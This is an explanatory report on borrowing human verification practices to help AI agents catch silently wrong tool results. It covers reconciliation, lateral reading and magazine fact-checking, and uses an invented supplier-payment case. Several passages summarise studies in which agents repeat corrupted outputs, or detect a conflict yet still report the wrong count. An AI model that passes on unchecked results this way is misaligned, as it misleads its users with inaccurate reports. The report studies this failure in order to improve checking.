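# Human professional verification practices as models for checking the tool results of AI agents

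## Why agents need to check tool results that look right

Professional verification practices are procedures that journalists, accountants, banks, hospitals and data engineers use to catch errors in information that looks correct. For example, a bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank's statement, and a bank may hold a large transfer until a second employee approves it. People who build AI agents have run into the same kind of error, and these procedures may suggest ways to catch it.

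An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on their results. A tool can be a web search, a database, a program that runs code or a connection to a payment system. Many tools are APIs, which let one program send a request to another and receive an answer. The tool result is what the tool returns, such as a list of records, a web page, a file or a status message. An agent usually sees the payments or documents it is working on only through these results, so a wrong result can make its answer wrong even if every later step is correct.

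A loud fault gives the model an explicit error, such as a connection timeout or an API error code. A silent fault is a result that is wrong but arrives in the expected form with no error message. *SilentProbe* (2026) documents an API whose job-type filter accepts "full_time" and "contract"; a request for "freelance" returns zero rows and a success status code. An agent that reads the empty list may well tell its user that there are no freelance jobs. Silent faults are common in tools that people use. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research APIs.

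### Kraishan's fault-injection study

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) broke tools on purpose to see what agents do with each kind of fault. Kraishan sampled 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose multi-step tasks run in small simulated environments such as a file system, a trading account, a travel-booking service or a car's controls. Kraishan then put a layer of code between the agent and its tools, and in each fault trial set the layer to break a single call. Later calls worked normally.

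Three of the faults were explicit failures: a timeout, a notice that the tool was no longer available, and an error rejecting an argument, as if a developer had renamed a parameter. In the silent condition, the call succeeded, but the layer altered the answer while keeping its type and shape. It changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list, or replaced a field. A condition without faults was the baseline.

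The experiment tested six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. One model in each pair was a reasoning variant, which deliberates at length before it acts. Every model ran every task twice in each of five conditions, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials tested a change to the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. In some trials the agent never called the affected tool, so the fault never occurred. Excluding those left 1,694 trials for analysis. A separate language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read each affected call, its result and the agent's next words, and coded whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also coded 92 trials by hand, and the labels matched in 85.9% of them.

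Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault, 58.8% of trials with a silent fault, and 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. The silent-fault figure is the least certain of the three (95% interval 45.7% to 71.2%), but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between loud and silent faults. Timing doesn't explain the gap either, because timeouts and corrupted values occurred at the same median step, and agents caught 91.6% of the timeouts.

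The three loud faults call for different reactions (retry, find another tool, rewrite the request), yet their detection rates are within a point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel and not to the content of tool results. That is slightly too strong, since 58.8% is well above 26.8% and the content must have some effect. But an agent can spot an error message without knowing anything about the task, whereas to spot a corrupted value it has to compare the value with something else. It might notice, for example, that the fuel reading exceeds the size of the tank, or that a list is shorter than it was a moment ago. In 41% of the silent trials, nothing the agent wrote indicated that such a comparison had revealed a problem.

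The 26.8% false alarm rate matters as much as the misses. If one tool result in twenty were silently wrong and Kraishan's rates carried over, an agent checking 1,000 results would flag about 29 of the 50 wrong ones and about 255 of the 950 correct ones. Only about one flag in ten would point to a real error, and anyone who had to follow up the flags would soon stop reading them. A useful check has to catch errors and keep false alarms down, and it is not clear that general wariness alone does both.

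More deliberation did not help either. Given the same task and fault, the reasoning variants treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered the task at about the same rate.

Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether a trial ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Models vary from run to run, and two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a silent fault matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, so by this measure the corruption seems to have done almost no damage. However, the measure covers only what the agent changed in the environment, not what it told the user. An agent that reads a wrong number and repeats it in a report changes nothing in the environment, so a high recovery score gives little assurance about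 an agent whose whole job is to report.

### Telling the model to check

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agent to check its results. For the two Claude models, Kraishan added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) asking the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it had expected. Overall detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 points for the reasoning variant, and neither change is distinguishable from chance. Detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

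This result comes from one wording tested on one model family, and Kraishan warns against reading it as a verdict on prompting. The study is also limited by its models, which date from 2025 or slightly before, and its tasks, which are simulations from a single benchmark. It coded what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed an anomaly but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. The system prompt also told agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may have conflicted with the added line.

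An older experiment had the opposite result. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models of that period simple equations together with the output of a broken calculator, which replaced a digit, shifted the magnitude or flipped the sign. The models tended to copy the wrong number, sometimes with an invented justification. Sun and colleagues then added a two-sentence disclaimer saying that the tool could be wrong and that the model should verify the output. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 went from 46% correct to 81%, and Command-R+ from 60% to 84%. GPT-4, already at 86%, gained three points. But when the models were asked only to accept or reject the output, the warnings also made the smaller models more likely to reject correct outputs.

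Kraishan attributes the difference to the fact that these models judged a single output on request, while an agent has to notice the anomaly in the middle of a task, while following a plan. It probably also matters whether the model can work out the answer itself. A model can calculate (2 + 3) × 5, so the disclaimer prompts it to compare the tool's output with its own answer, but it can't calculate the balance of a trading account this way. Sun and colleagues found that models rejected wrong outputs more often on equations they could solve unaided.

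Agents may also adopt a wrong tool result when they can work out the answer themselves. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results of three tools for 14 newer models. With no tool, the GPT models in the test solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems. When given a code tool with corrupted output, they adopted that output about half the time or more on the problems they could solve. How the output reaches the agent seems to matter a great deal. Across six models, agents adopted 40.2% of corrupted outputs from their own calls to the code tool, but only 1.8% when the same outputs appeared as information from the user. The conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool at all, so presentation may not account for the whole drop. In web search, the 14 models adopted an average of 68.0% of corrupted results, and a smaller test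 on Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 and two other frontier models still found roughly half, so the age of Kraishan's models is not a good reason to dismiss the problem.

Yang and colleagues also tried more specific instructions than Kraishan's. In one, they told the agent to make a single, substantively different check, rather than repeat the call, if a result conflicted with its knowledge or with the task. Adoption fell modestly, from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code tool and from 75.4% to 70.0% in web search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

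*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on a benchmark of chained tasks over 270 simulated tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with working tools and under 6% when a tool returned a silently corrupted result on its first call. A longer prompt raised the latter figure to about 28%. It warned that tools might fail and told the model to check whether fields were present, values were reasonable, and types matched the next step. Even with this prompt, recovery across the nine models averaged 37 points lower for silent faults than for loud ones. A careful reader could spot many of the corruptions, such as a violation of physics or an internal contradiction, in the result itself.

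The same prompt told agents that other combinations of tools might do the job and that they should stop and report if nothing worked, so part of the gain may come from knowing what to do about a bad result. An experiment on the harder tasks of that benchmark also suggests this. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used a program to test each result against rules learned from clean runs and attach a notice to any result that broke one. The notice named the broken rule and listed other tools the agent could use. Task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, although the agents without notices already had a prompt asking them to inspect unexpected outputs. When they removed the list of tools from the notice, the gain disappeared.

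### A particular comparison

An agent can't detect some silent faults by inspecting the result alone. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 liver samples and an agent asks how many came from women. The agent misnames the filter for sex, so the API drops it and returns 120, which doesn't look odd. The agent can check this answer by querying for the remaining samples, since the two counts must add up to 120. With the same misnamed filter, the second query also returns 120, making the sum 240. The agent now knows that it can't trust the first answer, even though it doesn't know the true count.

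Dip and colleagues built this comparison into the harness, the code that runs an agent's tool calls, and tested it on questions of this type with seven models. Agents with no safeguard gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. The rate was 73.3% with a prompt urging caution and 72.3% with a checklist. It fell to 1.7% when the harness ran the extra queries and withheld any count that failed the comparison. When a count is withheld, the agent mostly answers that it cannot be determined, rather than giving the right number. The comparison also misses faults that leave the sum intact.

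Professional verification procedures specify where workers can find something to compare a suspect item with, rather than relying mainly on their alertness. In reconciliation, accountants compare two separately kept records of the same events and must explain every difference. Under a four-eyes rule, an action takes effect only after a second person has examined and approved it. An instruction to check whether a result is as expected doesn't specify where to find a comparison.

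A good comparison can reveal a problem without changing what the agent reports. In one of Dip and colleagues' tests, a second model reviewed the results of the extra queries and flagged the count as suspect in 82.4% of the faulty runs. The agent received this warning as advice and still reported the count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Qwen models, whose written reasoning had mentioned a conflict in about nine out of ten runs where the models passed on a corrupted calculation. Detecting a discrepancy and getting the agent to act on it are therefore separate problems, and each needs its own solution.

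### The five parts of a check

Any check can be split into five parts. The trigger is the event that starts the check. The comparison defines which things the checker compares. The tolerance is the largest difference the checker accepts. The response is what happens when the difference exceeds the tolerance, and the record is what remains in writing afterwards. This is a working division, not any profession's standard, but it quickly shows what an instruction leaves out. The table applies it to a shop that counts its till at closing time and to the line Kraishan added to the prompt.

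| Part | Counting a shop till | Kraishan's prompt line |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Closing time, every day | After every tool call |
| Comparison | Cash in the drawer, less the morning's float, against the day's cash sales | The result against whatever the agent expected |
| Tolerance | €2 | None given |
| Response | Count again; if the gap remains, tell the manager before banking the cash | None, beyond the standing order to keep working |
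| Record | A signed sheet with both figures | None given |

Only the trigger in the right-hand column is definite. Everything else is left to the model, including what to compare the result with.

Sun and colleagues formally define tolerance as a threshold on the distance between a tool's output and the correct output. Errors beyond that threshold make the task's result worse. If an agent has to fetch a tomato, an object detector that mistakes the tomato for an apple ruins the errand, while a mistake about the bread beside the tomato does no harm. The threshold therefore depends on the task's purpose as well as on the tool.

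The till example also gives a first test of which parts of a check a designer can write down as agent behavior. A part passes if a stranger with the written text and the same data would do what its author would have done. "Tell the manager if the gap is more than €2" passes, but "Look into anything that seems off" fails because two careful people will look into different things. The test applies separately to using a rule and choosing one. Anyone can apply the €2 limit, but someone who knew how tills drift had to pick it, and may not be able to fully explain how. This is tacit judgment, a skill that a practitioner exercises reliably but can't state as rules.

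A program that checks results against written rules can miss errors the rules don't cover. When Panthi and Abdelfattah inserted faults devised by someone who had not seen the rules, their program detected about 46% of them. On one of the two models tested, it caught 83% of the errors that a rule about structured values could express, such as a number outside its possible range, but only 22% of the errors within plausible text.

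### An example: supplier payments in March

This report applies the different professions' procedures to one invented case. A company asks an agent for a short report on what it paid its suppliers in March, with a note on whether supplier A holds a valid safety certificate. The company pays its suppliers from one bank account, and no other money left that account in March. The agent has a payments tool, a web browser and an export from the bank.

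| Source | What the agent reads | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Payments tool | 100 payments, €84,000 in total | 124 payments, €103,500 in total |
| One entry among the 100 | €1,200 paid to supplier B | The €1,200 went to supplier A |
| Supplier A's website | Supplier A holds a safety certificate | The issuer's register lists the certificate as lapsed |
| Bank export | €250,000 opening balance, €15,000 receipts, €161,500 closing balance | The same |

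The agent has not opened the issuer's register or used the bank export yet. No tool has returned an error. The agent adds up the list correctly and drafts its report, which gives a total of €84,000 for 100 payments in March, includes a subtotal for each supplier, and describes supplier A as certified.

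## How lateral reading judges a source from outside it

Lateral reading means judging an unfamiliar source by leaving it and finding out what others say about it. Professional fact checkers do this with websites they don't know. Vertical reading means staying on the page and judging it by its own features, such as its design, references or tone. In the supplier example, the agent read vertically when it accepted the certificate claim on supplier A's own website.

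Vertical reading is weak because whoever publishes a page controls everything on it. A group that wants to look like a research institute can pay for a sober design and add footnotes. It has much less control over what newspapers, critics and public registers record about it.

Lateral reading is named after the row of tabs that a fact checker opens across the top of the browser. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes two related habits. Taking bearings means finding out who runs an unfamiliar site, and what they want, before reading it closely, usually by lateral reading. Click restraint means looking over a page of search results, including the web addresses and short extracts, before opening any of them.

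### Fact checkers, historians and students

Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites. They included historians because historians judge sources for a living, though mostly on paper. Participants could go anywhere on the internet and said what they were thinking as they worked. The table gives the average scores on three tasks.

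| Task and scale | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the American College of Pediatricians site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Describe the American Academy of Pediatrics site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Find out who is behind minimumwage.com (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Find out who paid for a lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The first two rows come from one task, in which participants compared two articles about bullying. The Academy is a professional body with 64,000 members. The College has perhaps 200 to 500 members, broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, and takes an anti-gay stance throughout its site. Its page had an official-looking logo, and its article had an abstract and references.

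Fact checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average. One left after eight seconds, searched for the organization's name, and read on Wikipedia how it had split from the Academy. He returned to the article over a minute later and stopped at a phrase saying no group should be singled out. He now took it as a coded reference to the children most likely to be bullied, including gay children, and said he would never have known this from the article alone.

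Most of the others were able readers, but they judged the page by what was on it, and the fact they needed was elsewhere. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, which they took as a sign of quality. Nine students never left the page, and 60% of the students chose the College as the more reliable source.

The second task concerned minimumwage.com, a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organization. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both, and neither site discloses this. All ten fact checkers traced the site to the firm, visiting six sites on average. Six historians and 40% of the students also did, some of them after a hint.

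Leaving a source helps only if the search finds sources other than the one being checked. One historian did leave the page, and typed the site's name into a search engine with a space in the middle and no quotation marks. Every result came from the organization she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got another useless page of results, and went back to the site.

In the third task, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security. The fact checkers were the slowest group, taking 2 minutes 8 seconds compared with 1 minute 42 seconds for the students. One checker spent nearly 20 seconds looking over the search results, skipped the first three because they came from the organization behind the lawsuit, and opened press reports and Wikipedia. A student found the same name slightly faster on a site created by a teachers' union. Both answers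 were right, but the scoring gave more credit for a name from an established news outlet. The last row of the table therefore measures how carefully people worked as well as whether they found the answer.

Wineburg and McGrew call the study exploratory, and they chose the sites themselves. Readers could learn the truth about minimumwage.com only from outside the site, so that task suited people who leave the page. The fact checkers also knew more than the other groups about news outlets and search engines. A comparison of professions can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of leaving the page. Experiments that teach the method to ordinary students come closer to separating them.

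### What students learned from the rule

Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, describes a trial that Wineburg led with about 500 high school students in one American city. Half of them took six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading and choosing among search results, while the other half had their usual government lessons. The researchers randomized groups of students rather than individuals, according to their own summary, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*. The students who took the lessons doubled their score on a test of dubious websites, but still earned only half of the possible points.

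*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared sections of a college civics course. Each of four instructors taught at least one section with the lessons and one without. Students solved a problem if they read laterally and reached the right judgment. Afterwards, the 136 students who had received the lessons solved an average of 1.07 of four problems, and the 94 others solved 0.03. The students with lessons did best on a suspicious news story, which 43.7% of them solved, and worst on a tweet or video from a campaign group or an industry association, which 14.2% solved. The tweet or video problem is the closest to supplier A's website, where a company describes itself.

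Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, added four one-hour modules to an online nutrition course and tested 87 students before and after, with no comparison group. One question asked whether a website that disputes climate science was trustworthy. Three students left the site to look for other sources before the modules, and 67 did so afterwards. Of those 67 students, 36 raised sound doubts about the site, while 31 either found it credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons.

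Most students learned to leave the page, but only about half of those who left it drew a sound conclusion. The instruction to leave is easy to write and follow, but weighing the results seems to need knowledge that a few hours of lessons don't supply. All three teams included people who had helped develop the lessons. Breakstone and colleagues don't know how long the improvement lasts.

### The practice as steps for an agent

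The following version turns the fact checkers' habits into steps that an agent with a search tool could carry out.

1. Find the name of the person or organization behind the page. The page's "About" section will do for the name, but the agent shouldn't rely on its description.
2. Search for that name in quotation marks, exclude the organization's own website, and add a term such as "funding" or "who is behind".
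3. Read the titles, addresses and extracts of all the results on the first page before opening any. Skip results from the organization and its partners, and open at least two that are independent of it and of each other.
4. If the outside sources give no reason for doubt, return to the page and use it. If they do, discard the page, or report the claim together with who is making it and what they stand to gain.

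The exclusion in the second step guards against the historian's problem with minimumwage.com. The wording of the query matters too. *ReadProbe* (2023) describes an early tool that used a GPT model to write lateral-reading questions for a search engine. The prompt required questions that the page didn't answer and that made sense on their own, without pronouns referring back to the page. An agent's queries need the same qualities, because the search engine receives only the query, not the page that prompted it.

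Of the five parts of a check, the trigger should be an unfamiliar publisher whose claim is about to enter the agent's answer. The fact checkers visited about six sites to judge one, and an agent that did the same for every page it opened would spend nearly all its time on these checks. It can save effort by reusing its judgment of each publisher for the rest of the task. For the comparison, the agent sets the publisher's account of itself against what others say about it. For the record, it lists the outside pages it relied on, with the date.

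The difficult part is deciding how bad an outside account must be before the agent discards a page. The steps don't specify this, and two careful people could easily disagree. A stranger could follow the first two steps exactly as their author would, but the third requires knowing which websites are independent of each other, and the fourth requires a judgment.

### Supplier A's certificate

Supplier A publishes the page and benefits from looking certified. A search for its name, excluding its own website, might turn up trade directories or customers' comments, but the directories may only repeat what supplier A told them. Even an excellent reputation wouldn't settle the question, since an honest company can forget to update its website.

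The agent therefore needs to check with the issuer, which knows the certificate's current status. It first investigates the issuer the same way, searching for it by name to learn whether it is a genuine certification body and where it keeps its register. It shouldn't just follow a link from supplier A's website, because a dishonest supplier could invent an issuer the way the public relations firm created a research institute.

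After finding the register, the agent looks up the certificate by its number or the company's full registered name, to avoid confusing the company with one that has a similar name. The register lists the certificate as lapsed, so the agent deletes "certified" from its draft and writes that supplier A claims a safety certificate on its website, but the issuer's register lists it as lapsed. It adds the date of the lookup, since supplier A might renew the certificate next week.

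If the issuer had no public register, the agent would have to write that supplier A claims to hold a certificate and that the agent could find no independent confirmation. That sentence is less useful to the company, but it doesn't present the supplier's claim as a fact.

### When searching makes things worse

Under some conditions, searching for more information makes people more likely to believe something false. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) showed this in five experiments with people in the United States, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Participants judged whether popular articles were true, usually within two or three days of publication. A panel of professional fact checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the right answer.

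In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before answering. This raised the chance that a participant would rate a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points. In the fifth experiment, the researchers required the search and recorded it with a browser extension, and the increase was 10.7 points.

In the second experiment, the same people rated articles before and after searching. Among those who had correctly rated an article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed their answer to false. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same articles several months later, when professional fact checks had had time to appear, searching still raised false belief by 6.6 points.

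Aslett and colleagues think data voids are part of the explanation. A data void is a topic or phrase on which search engines find little reliable material, so unreliable pages fill the results. False stories often use phrases of their own, and the sites that repeat those phrases tend to be the ones that repeat the story. One article in the fifth experiment claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with none of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered".

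The pattern held more widely. When participants searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned an unreliable site among the first ten results, against 21% for other queries. Leaving out the original article lowered the figures to 57% and 18%. The second of the agent's steps can therefore fail, because other sites may have reprinted a false story even if the agent excludes the publisher's own website.

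Copied headlines can't be the whole explanation, since they made up only about 9% of searches. The evidence that poor results cause false belief is also indirect. Searching raised false belief among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable news sites, which could mean a single link in the first ten. Searching had no detectable effect among people who saw only very reliable sites. But Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that people who get poor results may differ from the others in ways that also affect what they believe.

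The right answers were also somewhat uncertain, because the professional fact checkers agreed with each other only moderately. When the researchers reanalyzed four experiments using only the false articles whose verdict one changed vote couldn't overturn, the effect kept its direction but lost statistical significance in two of them.

These experiments don't refute lateral reading. Participants were checking a story, with little guidance on what to search for or which results to trust. A fact checker would instead look up the publisher and skip outlets that nobody else vouches for. Aslett and colleagues similarly distinguish simple advice to search from fuller courses, and they call for more tests of lateral reading.

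The experiments do undermine the plain instruction to search for confirmation, which is easy to put in an agent's prompt. In the first experiment, searching raised belief in true articles by 7.2 points and in false ones by 5.7 points. It raised belief in general more than it helped people tell true articles from false ones.

An agent can fall into the same trap if it builds its query from the wording of the page it is checking. It should describe the subject in ordinary terms and search separately for the publisher. It should also count independent publishers rather than pages, because ten sites that reprint one article are one source. If only unfamiliar sites carry the story, the agent should report that it found no reliable confirmation.

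### How language models judge sources

Language models can also judge a news site without searching. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 the homepage text of 2,302 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, an agency that scores news sites on criteria such as accuracy and transparency.

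The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini labeled 33% of those unreliable. All three models wrongly labeled reliable right-leaning outlets unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning outlets.

The researchers also used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades outlets' credibility as high, medium or low. The models mostly agreed with its high and low grades. GPT-4o mini rejected 75% of the outlets graded medium, while Gemini 1.5 Flash rejected about half.

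This was vertical reading by design, although the models may also have remembered some of the outlets from their training. The models explained reliable ratings with keywords such as "neutral tone" and "transparency", and unreliable ratings often with "sensationalism". Those signs help identify crude sites, but minimumwage.com linked to respected newspapers and calmly described its research as nonpartisan. High agreement with NewsGuard on ordinary news outlets therefore gives little assurance that models can judge sites designed to pass as something else. Newer models may read homepages better, but they still can't learn from a page what its publisher left out.

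*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to lateral reading. It was part of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. Human assessors researched 30 news articles on the open web. For each article, they listed the questions a careful reader should ask about its trustworthiness, with short answers. The competing systems then wrote a 250-word report on each article, citing passages from a fixed collection of web pages.

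Articles had about 18 expected answers on average. Assessors found that the 840 reports fully gave 5.0% of the expected answers, or about one per report, and partly gave another 7.8%. The reports contradicted only 0.8% of the expected answers, so they mostly failed by leaving things out.

The word limit made full coverage impossible, and the fixed collection didn't contain every answer. Even so, the best passages from all the systems together covered more than any single system did, so better searching and selection would have helped. The systems did better on a companion task, writing ten questions that a reader should investigate. They seem better at working out what to ask than at finding the answers and fitting them into a short report, though the two tasks used different scoring.

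One entry ranked its search results partly by how trustworthy each website was. According to *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026), this found more relevant passages from more trustworthy sites, but the system's questions and reports still matched the assessors' lists only moderately, and good sources don't help much when the questions are wrong.

### Whether a ratings database counts

An agent could skip most of this work by looking up a publisher's score in a database such as NewsGuard's. The TREC assessors, whom the organizers had trained in lateral reading, sometimes used similar ratings. For an article in The Verge, one of their questions was what The Verge is, and the expected answers include its credibility rating from Media Bias/Fact Check.

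The lookup has the basic feature of lateral reading, since the agent leaves the page to consult someone else about its publisher. It also supplies the tolerance that the four steps lack. Aslett and colleagues, for instance, counted a site as unreliable if NewsGuard scored it below 60 points. A program can apply that limit without judging the site itself, because NewsGuard's staff have already done so.

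However, a database gives one outsider's opinion and covers only some publishers. Media Bias/Fact Check had ratings for 977 of the 2,302 outlets that Loru and colleagues studied, and a service that rates news outlets has no reason to rate supplier A. An agent that treats a missing score as a low score will reject sound sources.

A score also applies to the whole outlet rather than to a particular claim. Low-quality outlets published many of the true articles in the experiments of Aslett and colleagues, so a low score doesn't prove a story false. An agent should treat a ratings lookup as one of the outside sources in the third step. A very low score for an unfamiliar news site may be reason enough to look for the information elsewhere. If the score is middling or missing, the agent has to continue the search.

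### Results with no outside reputation

Lateral reading requires a source that other people have written about. The company's payments tool is an internal API, so an agent that searched the web for its name would find nothing or something unrelated. The same is true of a private database, a status message or the output of a program the agent has just written. The company's staff may know that a tool is unreliable, and an agent that can reach them or their records of past faults should use that knowledge, though it helps the agent judge the tool in general rather than a particular result.

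For some results, the agent has to consider the tool separately from the claim it returns. If the payments tool returns a scanned invoice, nobody outside the company can vouch for the tool, but the agent can still investigate the business that sent the invoice. Similarly, if a file on the company's server is a report by an outside organization, the agent can investigate that organization.

Public tools have reputations, but a reputation doesn't help much in catching silent faults. A research database may deserve its good reputation and still ignore a misspelled filter, as in the tests by Dip and colleagues. Its reputation may even make the resulting wrong count more convincing. What others say about a source helps show whether its publisher is competent and honest, but such a publisher's tool can still return 100 payments when there were 124. To catch that error, the agent needs a second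 record of the same payments, such as the bank export it hasn't used yet.

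## How journalists trace each claim to its origin

Lateral reading helps a reader decide whether to trust a publisher, but even reliable publishers make mistakes, and writers misreport reliable sources. So before printing an article, some magazines have a fact checker who didn't write it check each statement against the document or person it came from.

Henry Luce began employing fact-checkers at *Time* in 1923, according to an essay on the history website Bunk. *The New Yorker* became strict about facts after it published an error-filled profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay in 1927, Colin Dickey recounts in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The practice takes a lot of work, and the Global Investigative Journalism Network notes that it is now far more common for reporters to check their own stories.

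### Checking an article before publication

Yvonne Rolzhausen, who leads fact-checking at *The Atlantic*, describes in *Word by Word, Line by Line* (2023) how she checked part of Graeme Wood's 2015 article on the Islamic State's beliefs.

Rolzhausen, a fact-checker at The Atlantic, starts with the writer, who adds footnotes giving the sources or talks her through them. She also asks what the writer is most worried about. When Ta-Nehisi Coates joined the magazine, he had to hand over his notes, his transcripts or recordings, and a phone number for every source, as Mother Jones reports. The checkers called every source.

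Next, the fact-checker underlines every fact to verify. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101* tells checkers to include "even things you think you know are true". It advises them to contact people early and work on easier facts while they wait for replies.

The checker then goes to the original source. In The Yale Review's *When Fact-Checking Meant Something*, the novelist Susan Choi recalls checking film reviews for *The New Yorker*. She went to a screening with a sheet of the dialogue the reviewer had quoted and compared it with the film.

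When the source is a person, the checker should ask questions that leave room for an unexpected answer. Wood's draft attributed a remark about declaring a caliphate to friends of Musa Cerantonio, one of his main sources. When Rolzhausen asked Cerantonio about it, he said the remark came from someone he knew from chat rooms, not a friend. Wood realized who it was and changed the line. If Rolzhausen had asked only whether the statement was correct, Cerantonio might have said yes.

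The magazine doesn't automatically drop a quotation when the person quoted objects to it. The checker makes sure that the quotation is accurate, attributed to the right person and presented in a fair context. Rolzhausen also asked a preacher and a scholar about a passage on leaders who failed to appoint a caliph, and both found the wording too strong. She takes problems like this back to the writer and suggests new wording. If she and the writer disagree, an editor can decide.

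Checkers record the source of each fact as they work. Nieman Storyboard (2025) describes an older system in which each highlighted fact had a number matching an entry in a list of sources. According to a passage reposted in *Fact-checking done correctly* (2020), Rolzhausen notes in the margin which source supports which fact so that she can find the evidence months later.

Dickey points out that an article can pass every check and still be wrong in its assumptions or conclusions.

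Political fact-checkers such as PolitiFact and FactCheck.org select statements that politicians have already made in public and publish a verdict on each. The media scholar Lucas Graves spent time with these fact-checkers and described their work in *Deciding What's True* (2016) and later research. They choose a claim, ask the speaker for evidence, trace where the claim came from, consult experts, and show their work so that readers can follow it.

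A magazine checker has to check every claim, not only the interesting ones, because the magazine is responsible for everything it prints. The checker's work leads to a corrected article rather than a verdict, and readers don't usually see the checker's notes. An agent that checks its own draft is likewise responsible for everything in it, but it should also show its work, since its user may have no other way to judge the answer.

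### Splitting a draft into claims

Researchers first automated parts of this work to measure how accurate language models were. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) split generated biographies into statements with one piece of information each and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) also rewrote each statement so that it made sense on its own, then had a model search Google for evidence.

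Later systems have replaced both, but they still split text into claims. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from real users and checked the answers with a tool called Loki. It splits an answer into claims, selects those worth checking, searches for evidence and gives a verdict on each. The researchers used Loki only for questions with a verifiable factual answer, not for those that call for comparison or advice.

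These tools look for any evidence that bears on a claim, whereas a magazine checker starts with the writer's source. An agent's draft often needs the checker's approach. For example, a web search might confirm that supplier B exists, but it can't show what the company paid supplier B in March.

An agent could carry out the magazine procedure as follows.

1. List every factual statement in the draft, including calculated numbers and anything the wording implies.
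2. Link each statement to the passage, record or field that supports it. For a calculated number, give the inputs and the calculation.
3. Reopen the source instead of relying on an earlier summary. Confirm that it is the right document, and read the text around the passage.
4. If the source only repeats someone else's information, look for the original. Ask for the record and read the value from it, rather than asking whether the expected value is correct.
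5. Correct what the source contradicts, and label what the agent couldn't verify. Check again any sentence that changes afterwards.

Splitting a draft into claims can distort its meaning if the claims lose their context. For example, if a program extracts "supplier A has a safety certificate" from the agent's corrected sentence about the lapsed certificate, it will check a claim that the draft doesn't make.

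The table shows what the agent would find if it checked three statements from its current draft.

| Statement | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company paid its suppliers €84,000 in March | Sum of the list from the payments tool | The sum is correct, but nothing shows that the list is complete |
| Supplier B received €1,200 | One entry in the same list | The entry matches, but the agent has no invoice or reply from supplier B |
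| Supplier A's certificate has lapsed | The issuer's register | Confirmed by the issuer on the date of the lookup |

The €84,000 total is correct only if the company made no other supplier payments that month. The agent could check this if the tool also returned a total count or a link to another page of results. Otherwise it has to label the total as unverified. The label doesn't reveal the 24 missing payments, but it tells the user where the report might be wrong.

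Names and numbers need only a simple rule, that the draft must match its source except for rounding. It is much harder to specify how far a paraphrase may differ from its source, so Rolzhausen asked people who knew the subject.

### Citations in deep-research reports

Deep-research agents search the web many times and write long reports with links to their sources, so they already appear to do the second step. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the linked pages supported the text. They ran 14 models on research questions from two public benchmarks and used a program to pair each sentence with its citation. They then tested whether each link worked and used a language model to judge whether the page covered the same topic as the sentence and supported its facts.

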